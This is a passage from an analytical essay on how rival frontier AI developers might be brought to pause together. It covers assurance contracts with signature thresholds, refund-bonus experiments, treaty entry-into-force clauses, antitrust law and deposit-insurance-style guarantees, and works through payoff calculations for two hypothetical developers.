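Alexander and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagree mainly about the rows. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, Alexander said that "a really good Plan C+" had a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka found it extremely wild to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of six to 12 months. If he is right, the careful company's system is nearly as dangerous as anyone else's, and Alexander's analogies are much weaker. Pace's counter-analogies assume Habryka is right. In one, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government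 should reward the militia or arrest it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, disagrees partly about the game itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Plan C is equivalent to openly domineering calls to win the race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". If two developers each think their own system is a quarter as dangerous as the other's, each will stop for good only if it sees at least a 38% chance that the other will follow. Both may therefore keep racing, although at most one can be right about the relative danger.

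Some of the dispute is moral. A person who thinks it wrong to help build something that might kill everyone won't see a low chance that rivals would also pause as a reason to keep building.

Irving and Alexander disagree more about how companies will behave than about safety. Getting a company to promise to pause if others do looks easier than getting it to pause first, since a company willing to pause alone should also be willing to pause with others. Irving replies that the conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses first, as he proposes, faces the same ambiguity later, when it must judge whether anyone has followed. But until the evidence is clear, it stays paused, while a company that has only made a conditional promise keeps racing.

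## Can a contract that binds only when enough others sign solve the problem?

A developer that pauses first is exposed until its rivals follow. One that promises to pause if others do can wait for ever, because nobody has settled which others have to pause, or by when. An assurance contract settles both in advance. It is a pledge that binds its signatories only if enough others sign, and it works like this:

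1. An organiser defines restraint (for instance, no training run above a certain size for a year) and sets a deadline and a threshold of k signatures out of n developers.
2. Each developer signs or doesn't.
3. If at least k have signed by the deadline, every signatory must restrain.
4. If fewer have signed, nobody owes anything, and the signatories can race as before.

Alder and Birch could sign such a contract with k = 2. Take W = 1, L = −1, D = −9 and a q of 15%. Without a contract, Alder gets −2.20 if it restrains alone and −1.35 if both race, which is why it has to be 63% sure of Birch. With the contract, and assuming both race if it fails, Alder's payoffs are:

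| | Birch signs | Birch doesn't sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alder signs** | 0 | −1.35 |
| **Alder doesn't sign** | −1.35 | −1.35 |

The −2.20 has gone, because Alder isn't bound if Birch doesn't sign. However little Alder trusts Birch, it can't lose by signing.

The contract also rules out the −0.50 that Alder would get by racing alone, since Birch isn't bound unless Alder signs. It can therefore help even in a prisoner's dilemma. At a q of 5%, mutual restraint is still worth more to each developer than mutual racing (0 against −0.45), so both would gain if both signed. But each would then gain 0.50 by breaking the contract, so somebody would have to enforce it.

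### When nobody signs

If Alder expects Birch not to sign, Alder's signature would make no difference, so it has no reason to sign. Birch can reason the same way, so "nobody signs" is still an equilibrium.

If signing costs something, such as legal fees or a fall in the share price, nobody signing becomes a sturdier equilibrium. Suppose the cost is 0.05. Alder gains 1.35 if Birch signs too, so it should sign only if the chance of that is above 0.05/1.35, or about 4%, which is far below the earlier 63% threshold. But if five developers must all sign and they decide independently, each needs to think that each of the other four is at least 44% likely to sign.

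Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the problem using the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident gets 900 if everyone helps to build it, 950 if the others build it without him, and −100 if he works and the others don't. He may stay at home because he fears wasting his effort, which is the assurance problem, or because he hopes to benefit from the dike without working on it, which is free riding.

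If the mayor starts work only when enough volunteers turn up, residents no longer risk the −100 from helping when too few others do. Free riding is still better than helping, by 950 to 900. If the mayor starts only when *everyone* turns up, free riding is no longer better, because a single absence leads to a flood. The town may still flood, though. A resident who expects the others to stay away has no reason to go to the town hall, and if all the residents expect this, nobody goes and their expectation is correct.

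### Paying signatories when the contract fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which adds a bonus for those who signed if the threshold is missed. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example. Ten people would each get $100 of benefit from something that costs $800. An entrepreneur offers to provide it if all ten pay $80, and promises $5 to everyone who pledged if any of the ten refuses. Pledging brings $5 if someone else refuses, and a $100 benefit for $80 if the other nine pledge. It is the better choice whatever a person expects the others to do, so all ten pledge and the entrepreneur never pays the $5.

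For Alder and Birch, let b be the bonus, c the cost of signing and p the chance that the other signs. Signing is better if

p(R − P) + (1 − p)b > c

If b is larger than c, this is true for every p. With a cost of 0.05 and a bonus of 0.10, Alder gets −0.05 by signing if Birch signs and −1.30 if Birch doesn't, against −1.35 in both cases if it stays out. Alder therefore does better by signing, whatever it expects Birch to do. The bonus can be small because it has to cover only the cost of signing, not the cost of holding back while a rival races.

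The bonus can't make developers prefer restraint. If they would rather race than all hold back, then in Tabarrok's model one developer fewer than the threshold signs, the contract fails, and the organiser pays everyone who signed. An organiser who offers a bonus therefore risks losing money if the developers only claim to prefer restraint. In crowdfunding, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) find in *Signaling Quality* that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses, so investors can take the offer as a sign of quality.

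The result is also weaker when the organiser doesn't know how much each person values success. Tabarrok considers a large group whose values are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, an organiser who wants the highest profit sets the threshold at about half the group, and the contract succeeds only half the time. A LessWrong post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that the difficulty of finding people who value the good highly enough will usually keep such contracts from raising much money. An organiser in AI would have only a handful of leading developers to study, but outsiders know little about what any of them would give up for a pause.

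### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested refund bonuses by asking people to pledge money to a shared project and returning it, with a bonus, if the total falls short. In the first study, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), people pledged simultaneously to a single project, with bonuses of 25%, 50% or 75% of each pledge. Bonuses could raise the success rate, but very high ones lowered it, as the theory predicts. For example, if a project would bring a group a net gain of 150 but just missing the target would bring it 225 in bonuses, the group does better by just missing it. In *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019), people could choose among several projects and add to their pledges over time, and bonuses raised the success rate from 30% to 60%.

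Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, used groups of ten students. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars within two minutes, and everyone could see the pledges as they came in. A successful project paid each student a private amount between 20 and 100, whether or not that student had pledged. One version of the refund bonus covered every pledge, and another covered only those made in the first minute.

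| Bonus if the target is missed | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall in the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.5% of 170 | 86 |
| 20% of any pledge | 60.5% of 220 | 29 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 67.0% of 230 | 50 |

Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so all deserved funding. Without a bonus, more than half failed, even though nobody could lose a pledge to a failed campaign. The difference between the two bonuses wasn't statistically significant, but the early bonus cost less and discouraged students from waiting until the last seconds to see what others would do. An organiser of an AI contract could copy the early bonus by offering it only to those who sign within the first month.

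The organiser should still expect to pay the bonus sometimes. Cason and colleagues compare it to deposit insurance, which in theory never has to pay out because it prevents bank runs, but a third of their campaigns with the early bonus failed.

Students could pledge a small amount of money, but a signatory of an AI contract either holds back or doesn't. A newer experiment, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), is closer to the AI case. Owners of separate assets decided whether to sell to a buyer who needed several of them but not all, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. When owners were promised a bonus for agreeing to a sale that fell through, they agreed 35% more often by the second half of the sessions, and the buyer got enough assets nearly twice as often.

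### Treaties that wait for enough members

Many treaties contain an assurance contract in their entry-into-force clause. A state that ratifies the treaty agrees to be bound by it, but the main obligations start only when enough states have ratified.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 ratifications to take effect. These had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, pulled out in 2001, which left Russia, with about 17%, able to block the treaty. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

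The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 and has never taken effect, although more than 170 states have ratified it. It takes effect only if 44 named states, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, all ratify it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but haven't ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

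The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty binds no one until all 44 states on a list have ratified it, so in theory ratifying should carry little risk. But under international law, a state that has signed a treaty is expected not to undermine it in the meantime, and ratifying can lose a government support at home (the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999). A long list also makes it less likely that the treaty will ever take effect. If each of the 44 states were 95% likely to ratify, and they decided independently, all of them would do so only about one time in ten.

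If the threshold is low, a contract can take effect without the parties whose restraint matters most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only 50 ratifications and took effect in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### Choosing the threshold for AI

Suppose five developers have the payoffs above. Four put q at 15%, and the fifth puts it at 5%. If all five race, each of the four expects a payoff of −1.86 and the fifth expects −1.02.

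Under a contract that needs all five signatures, the fifth developer gets 0 by signing and −1.02 by refusing, so it signs. Under a contract that needs only four, it can get 0.50 by racing alone while the others sign. The four would then expect −2.20 each, which is worse than if everyone had raced, so they have good reason not to sign either. Lowering the threshold makes the contract fail here because it lets the least worried developer stay out. If the fifth also put q at 15%, it would join the other four voluntarily, and a threshold of four would be enough.

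In Tabarrok's model, too, when the threshold k is smaller than the full group, exactly k people sign and the rest benefit without paying. Nothing in the contract determines who stays out.

A threshold of five, on the other hand, gives every developer a veto. One of them may refuse because it would rather race, because its lawyers object, or because, like Russia in 2004, it can get something in return for signing. The sensible compromise is probably to require signatures only from the developers that could win or cause a disaster. The contract could name them, as the test-ban treaty does, or require signatories to hold a set share of the world's AI computing power, as Kyoto did with emissions. A list of names is simpler, but it goes out of date faster when a new developer catches up.

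A developer also has to be worse off if its refusal blocks the contract. In the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues, the laggard has no reason to sign, because the frontrunner pauses even if the laggard refuses. The contract works best among developers that would all race without it.

### Conditional pledges in AI

No leading AI company appears to have signed a pause pledge with a stated threshold, but several people have asked for something close to one. In September 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get Hassabis to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if the other major developers did the same. Hassabis's answer at Davos four months later only partly met that request.

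OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a different kind of conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The promise depends on one rival's progress, values and attention to safety, and OpenAI decides whether any rival has met the condition.

Developers would first have to choose what the contract commits them to. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists four levels of international agreement from Amodei's September essay, in order of difficulty. The first bans a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The second requires tests before release. The third sets a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, and the fourth substantially limits the overall rate of development, or even pauses it.

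Each level could have its own threshold. A country that stops its AI models from helping to make biological weapons loses little if others don't, so that threshold could be a handful of signatures. The speed limit would need everyone near the front to sign. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If so, a signatory would also lose less if a rival cheated.

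Employees could sign such contracts too. The Anthropic researcher whose resignation preceded the September calls left alone, and one person's departure rarely changes a company's plans. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned, and he returned within days. A pledge to stop work on a training run once, say, half of the team had signed would give each researcher some of that leverage without the risk of acting alone. The 1,200 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made no such commitment.

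An organiser also has to decide whether to publish names before the threshold is reached. Keeping them secret protects employees from their managers, or companies from their investors, if the contract fails, but publishing them can encourage others to sign. Cason and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's advice to fundraisers to start with those sure to give and then show the list to the undecided.

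### What the contract leaves unsolved

Even if every leading developer signed the contract, detecting cheating would still require the access for inspectors discussed earlier. The contract also wouldn't bind anyone who hadn't signed it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addressed this problem by restricting its members' trade in those chemicals with states that hadn't joined. AI companies can't impose trade restrictions, but governments could, for instance on chips.

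A signatory may also change its mind. Suppose a safety breakthrough lowers Alder's estimate of q from 15% to 5% halfway through a one-year pause. Alder is now in a prisoner's dilemma and would gain by racing alone, even if it signed sincerely. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice, usually three or six months. An AI contract would need a notice period long enough for the others to restart their own training. Otherwise they would again face the loss from holding back while a rival races, which the contract was meant to remove.

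### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law already discourages firm promises to slow down, and it is a bigger obstacle to a contract, because a contract with named parties, a defined limit on training and a threshold is written proof of an agreement. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and the classic example is an agreement among competitors to limit output. Companies face fines of up to $100 million and individuals up to ten years in prison, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

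The agreement itself is the offence, even if nobody carries it out. Signing might therefore expose a company to liability even if the threshold were never reached, though no court seems to have considered such a case. This risk reduces the payoff from signing, as the 0.05 above does, but the reduction could be far larger. It therefore makes it more likely that nobody signs.

The waiver that Amodei asks for would remove this obstacle. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. The government used the Act this way in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but private parties could still sue.

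Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", the Los Angeles Times reports. His objection is strong if the group would write standards that everyone else had to meet, because a large company can comply more cheaply than a small one. It is weaker if the agreement would slow only the companies that signed it, since Cohere would gain ground on those rivals. A government could grant a waiver for agreements that slow only the signatories and refuse one for agreements that set standards for everyone.

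It could also protect everyone who signs by a certain date, whether or not the threshold is reached. A company would then have little legal reason to wait and see who else had signed. But the protection would cover only American law, and the European Union's competition rules apply to any agreement that restricts competition in its market, wherever the companies are based.

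## Can a lone restrainer be insured against rivals who keep racing?

An assurance contract doesn't help a developer whose rivals refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat. Another remedy is a guarantee to compensate anyone who holds back while others race. Governments guarantee bank deposits for a similar reason, and the theory of bank runs explains how such a promise can work without costing anything.

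### Why sound banks fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains how a sound bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to. A bank lends money for years but lets its customers withdraw theirs at any time. Suppose 100 people deposit $1 each. Each dollar the bank invests returns $2 after two years, but only $1 if the bank ends the investment after one. The bank promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and those who wait split what is left after two. After one year, 25 depositors need their money and 75 can wait.

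- If only the 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $30, and the other $70 grows to $140. Each of the 75 gets $1.87, so they were right to wait.
- If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay only 83 of them. Anyone who waits gets nothing, so everyone is right to run.

A bank run and no run are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Waiting becomes the worse choice once 67 people withdraw. Anything that makes depositors expect a run, such as a bad earnings report or a run on another bank, can therefore cause one.

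In the model, a government can remove the second equilibrium because it can tax people after they have withdrawn, whereas the bank can't take its payments back. If too many people withdraw, the government takes 20 cents from each of them, which leaves them with $1. The bank can then keep the remaining investments going, and anyone who waited gets $2. People who can wait now do better by waiting whatever the others do, so nobody runs, and the government never collects the tax. (It does have to collect some tax if the number of people who need their money early varies unpredictably.)

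Diamond and Dybvig mention a model closer to AI restraint, in which people hesitate to adopt something that is useful only if others adopt it too. Insurance against being the lone adopter persuades everyone to adopt, so here too the insurer pays nothing.

A guarantee protects a bank only if it covers enough of the depositors. American deposit insurance normally stops at $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. In March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and the bank failed.

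The bank's own terms also affect the risk of a run. *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) models depositors who each have a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the bank's prospects, as in a global game, so a run occurs only when those prospects fall below a certain point. Promising more to people who withdraw early raises that point, because it makes withdrawing more attractive and leads each depositor to expect more of the others to withdraw. If the bank promised only $1 per dollar deposited, runs would happen only when ending the investments early was best for everyone. The paper still finds that a bank should usually promise somewhat more than that, but less than it would if runs were impossible.

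### A guarantee for one developer

Return to Alder and Birch, with W at 1, L at −5, D at −9 and q at 15%. As before, restraining alone pays −5.60, which is a lone-restraint loss of 2.55, and matching a rival's restraint gains 0.50. Now suppose somebody promises to pay Alder an amount G if it restrains while Birch races. Its confidence threshold becomes

p* = (2.55 − G) / (3.05 − G)

| Guarantee (G) | Confidence Alder needs in Birch |
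| --- | --- |
| None | 84% |
| 1.00 | 76% |
| 2.05 | 50% |
| 2.30 | 33% |
| 2.50 | 9% |
| Above 2.55 | none |

A guarantee below about 2 doesn't help much. A guarantee of 2.05 lowers the threshold to one half. A guarantee of 2.55 removes it, and above that, restraint is Alder's best choice whatever Birch does.

Birch doesn't need its own guarantee because it can work out that Alder will restrain. Birch then gets 0 by restraining and −0.50 by racing, so it also restrains, and the insurer pays nothing.

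But Birch has to know about Alder's guarantee. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, study offers that win over one party at a time. Such offers can work when everyone can see them, but not when each offer is private and a party that receives an unexpected one doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. A secret government promise to Alder would therefore make Alder restrain but leave Birch expecting a race.

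The insurer could also cover Birch, in case Birch doubts that Alder trusts the promise. This would not increase the largest possible bill, because at most one of the two developers can be the lone restrainer.

Even a guarantee too small to make restraint dominant can change the outcome if the developers have small private doubts about the danger. In the global game where Alder's and Birch's systems are equally dangerous, both race at any q below 21.6% without a guarantee. A guarantee of 1 for each lowers that switching point to 15.9%, and a guarantee of 2 lowers it to 10.4%, just above the point where mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Like the bank's terms, the guarantee changes the odds of a race without giving anyone new information about the danger.

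### Several developers

In a Boston University lecture, *Contracting for Coordination*, Halac (2024) explains how to get a group to join a project that nobody wants to join alone. Suppose joining costs each of two people 1 if the other also joins and 2 if not. If the organiser pays each slightly more than 1, both joining is an equilibrium, but so is both staying out. To rule out the second outcome, the organiser has to pay one of them slightly more than 2, so that this person will join even alone. The other, knowing this, will join for slightly more than 1.

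With more people, the organiser ranks them and pays each one enough to join even if only those ranked higher do. Halac takes this result from Segal's *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003), which studies cases where an organiser can't choose the equilibrium or can't offer people different terms. If the people are identical, the ranking is arbitrary, but they still get different amounts. *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003) finds that negligible differences between people can lead to large differences in their rewards.

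For example, suppose there are five developers. Restraining alone leaves a developer 2.55 worse off than racing, and this loss falls by 0.85 for each rival that also restrains. The insurer can then promise slightly more than 2.55 to one developer, slightly more than 1.70 to a second, slightly more than 0.85 to a third and a token amount to a fourth. The fifth restrains without a guarantee because, when the other four restrain, it does 0.85 better by restraining than by racing.

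Restraint is harder to insure in the simple model of the AI race. Only restraint by all five developers prevents a race, and a developer that holds back loses the most, 2.55, when just one rival races, because joining would have given it an even chance of winning. So four of the five developers each need a guarantee of more than 2.55. If the fifth raced anyway, the insurer would owe more than 10.20 in total.

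A company without a guarantee would probably complain that the government was favouring its competitors, but it would have less reason to complain than the second person in Halac's example, who receives less even when the project succeeds. A guarantee pays out only if restraint fails, so no developer gets any money if every developer shows restraint.

### Whom to cover first

Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, ask who should get a limited subsidy. If two people are deciding whether to join a project, the whole subsidy should go to the one who cares less about its success. The other responds more to what their partner does, so the higher chance that the partner will join is enough to motivate them.

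The developer that fears losing the AI race less depends less on what its rival does. Suppose Birch has an L of −1, Alder still has an L of −5, and both put q at 15%. The next table compares a guarantee with a subsidy that a developer gets for restraining, whatever its rival does.

| Who gets the money | Subsidy that makes mutual restraint risk-dominant | Guarantee that does the same | Either one, if restraint must be dominant |
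| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birch | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Alder | 1.42 | 2.26 | 2.55 |

Covering Birch is much cheaper, even though Alder is more afraid of being left behind. The guarantee has to be larger than the subsidy, but the subsidy costs money even if both restrain.

Sákovics and Steiner show that it isn't always best to subsidize first the developer that is closest to restraining anyway. Suppose Alder puts q at 30%, so that its threshold is 51% and Birch's is 63%. A subsidy of 0.19 to Birch makes mutual restraint risk-dominant, while a subsidy to Alder would have to be 0.58 to do the same. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, derives a similar order for a large class of contracts, starting with the agents that have the lowest weight. In the game between Alder and Birch, a developer's weight is how much its choice depends on its rival's.

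When there are many people, the subsidy should also favour those whose choices affect the others most. Shopping malls do this by giving large rent discounts to department stores, which attract customers for the smaller shops but don't depend much on them. An AI counterpart would be a leading developer that others watch closely but that cares little about what they do. But Sákovics and Steiner assume a very large number of small players and say their model doesn't cover the influence of a large individual one, and all the leading AI developers are large.

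### When the insurer has to pay

If q is 5%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a guarantee doesn't secure mutual restraint. With L still at −5, a developer gets −5.20 by restraining alone and −2.35 if both race. Guaranteeing Alder 3 raises its payoff from restraining alone to −2.20, so it would restrain even if Birch raced. But when Alder restrains, Birch gets 0.50 by racing and 0 by restraining, so Birch races and the insurer has to pay.

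Insuring Birch as well doesn't produce mutual restraint, because racing alone still has a higher payoff than mutual restraint. The guarantee raises only the payoff from restraining alone, so each developer would restrain if the other raced and race if the other restrained.

The same thing happens if Alder is worried and Birch is not. An insurer therefore has to know something about the developer it doesn't cover. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch is a determined racer, a guarantee of 2.55 to Alder will cost it about 0.26 on average. That may be a good price for a 90% chance of mutual restraint, but the insurer has to be able to pay the full 2.55.

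### Who could pay, and in what

Diamond and Dybvig think a government is the natural insurer of deposits, because private insurers can promise only what their reserves can cover, while a government can tax. In AI, a government could tax the companies that raced, or the one that won, and give the money to those that held back. But it can't tax companies in another country this way, and no third party is rich enough to compensate the United States or China for losing a race to superintelligence.

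A disaster would make the guarantee worthless, because there might be nobody left to pay it or receive it. Alder's guarantee can pay out only in the 85% of cases where Birch wins safely, so it would have to pay 3.00 in those cases to be worth 2.55 on average. Since 3.00 is half the difference between winning and losing, the guarantee has to make up for the even chance of winning that Alder gave up, but it doesn't have to make losing as good as winning.

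Money might insure a company that restrains itself alone, since its investors want a return and its staff may own shares. But a guarantee that protected the investors in Anthropic's $81.3 billion share sale against a lost race would have to be about that large. A government that fears domination by a rival would probably accept no amount of money, and a company's founders may care more about who controls advanced AI than about money.

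A short pause is much cheaper to insure, since Alder could lose as little as 0.255 if it resumed after a tenth of the race. A government could more realistically compensate a company for six weeks of idle computing power, and perhaps for some lost sales, than for losing the race. Compensating it for researchers who left during the pause would be harder.

Before deposit insurance, banks could also defend against runs by stopping withdrawals once a certain number of people had taken their money out. Depositors who could wait then knew that the bank would keep enough for them, so they had no reason to run. The AI counterpart would be a limit on how capable any developer's system could become, which would also limit how far a restrainer could fall behind. This limit would not require an insurance fund, but someone would have to be able to enforce it on developers who wanted to keep racing.

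### Moral hazard and false claims

Insurance can encourage the behaviour it protects against, which economists call moral hazard. Diamond and Dybvig expected that deposit insurance would also require bank regulation, because bank managers can take more risks with depositors' money when the depositors feel safe. In the 1980s many American savings and loan associations made reckless investments with insured deposits, and their failures cost taxpayers more than $100 billion.

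An AI guarantee could have similar effects if it were too generous. If Alder's guarantee were above 5.60, Alder would be better off restraining while Birch raced than if both held back. It would then have no reason to help bring Birch into an agreement, and might even prefer to provoke it. (Refund bonuses that are too large have the same effect on crowdfunding.)

A developer that expected to lose anyway would also want this insurance. If Alder had only a 10% chance of winning a mutual race, its loss from restraining alone would be 0.51, and a guarantee of 2.55 would pay it five times that. The insurer would therefore have to estimate each developer's chances of winning, which every developer would have a reason to exaggerate.

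A developer could also claim to restrain while secretly racing. Suppose the guarantee is 2.55, Birch races openly, and Alder trains a model in a data centre that nobody inspects. Alder wins half the time and collects its payment when Birch wins safely. Its expected payoff is about −1.78, compared with −3.05 if it honestly restrains. If the insurer would catch the cheating half the time, it would have to refuse payment and impose a penalty of at least 1.28 to make cheating unprofitable.

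A bank's records show exactly who has withdrawn and when, but an insurer of AI restraint would have to judge whether developers had paused or raced. It would have to decide whether a delayed training run counted as a pause if smaller experiments continued, and whether a rival's new product counted as racing. Both sides would have reasons to dispute these decisions, which could involve billions of dollars.

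### Sharing the prize

A guarantee of a given size lowers the threshold more if the winner pays it than if an outside insurer does. Suppose a developer that races and wins safely must pay 1.21 to a rival that held back. The payment reduces both the loss from restraining alone and the gain from racing alone. With q at 15% and L at −5, the threshold falls from 84% to 50%. An outside insurer would have to pay twice as much for the same result.

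Sharing can also change the type of game, which outside insurance can't do. When q is 5%, a payment of more than 0.53 makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Just above 0.53, each developer would still need to be almost certain that the other will show restraint. Lowering that threshold to 50% would take a payment of about 1.76.

In 2020, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed something similar, a "windfall clause" under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The clause was meant to distribute the benefits of AI widely, and a developer that had held back would have no special claim on the money. The clause could work as insurance if it gave such developers a share.

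It is harder to ensure that the winner keeps its promise after it has won, when the others may have no way to enforce it. Companies can also change their rules well before then. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

A winner could share its technology instead of money. This might reassure a government that fears domination, because a country with the same systems would be harder to dominate. But it would give another party a system that could be dangerous if misused, and such promises have failed before. In 1943 Britain merged much of its atomic bomb project into the American one, and the next year Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war. In 1946 Congress, where few people knew of the agreement, banned sharing atomic information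 with other countries, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

### OpenAI's charter clause

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. This looks like a guarantee for a rival. Shapira thinks the clause "kind of sounds like pausing", because the two efforts would in effect merge into one that could proceed carefully.

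But the clause helps only the project that is ahead. A developer that paused early and fell behind would never come close to AGI, so OpenAI would owe it nothing. The clause offers some protection to a leader that wants to slow down just before reaching AGI, since OpenAI would not overtake it, but other rivals still could.

OpenAI's charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Diamond and Dybvig explain why such discretion weakens a guarantee. A central bank that may lend to failing banks, but doesn't have to, prevents runs less reliably than deposit insurance because depositors may doubt that it will lend. In the 1930s the Federal Reserve lent too little to failing banks. A leading developer considering slowing down would likewise have to guess whether OpenAI would judge it safety-conscious enough.

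### Technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a deal that comes closer to compensating a restrainer. A country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty in which most of them promise not to build nuclear weapons.

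Regular payments would not work, because once the leader was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up and the leader would stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take it and keep racing. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the deal. This can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

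The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard also matters. If both the prize for being first and the benefits from ordinary AI progress are high, the laggard has to be close enough that the leader needs a deal, but in some conditions not too close. ChinaTalk's estimate of how far Chinese developers are behind can't be used to judge whether the current gap is suitable, because the model doesn't measure the gap in months.

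The nuclear precedent is encouraging but has more than one explanation. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but nuclear-armed allies also protected many of the others. Some critics think civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology. For AI, it may be even harder to find discoveries to share that would help a laggard without helping it build the systems it has promised to forgo.

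This deal also differs from insurance because the leader keeps developing the technology and pays the laggard the whole time, whereas a successful guarantee leads both sides to hold back and never has to be paid out. Stafford and Trager argue that the race would still be less dangerous, since the leader would have more time to reflect before deploying a risky system and the laggard would not repeat the leader's mistakes.

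An NPT-style bargain would also require the United States to reverse its policy, if it is the leader and China the laggard. The NPT's nuclear powers offered technology to countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. American policy has mainly tried to make it harder for China to stay in the AI race by restricting its access to advanced chips, whether or not China would agree to hold back.

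No AI company or government appears to have proposed a guarantee specifically for a developer that stops while its rivals continue. Subsidies for holding back exist elsewhere. Since the 1980s, for example, the American government has paid farmers to leave some of their land unplanted, regardless of what their neighbours do. Satellite images can show whether the land is planted.
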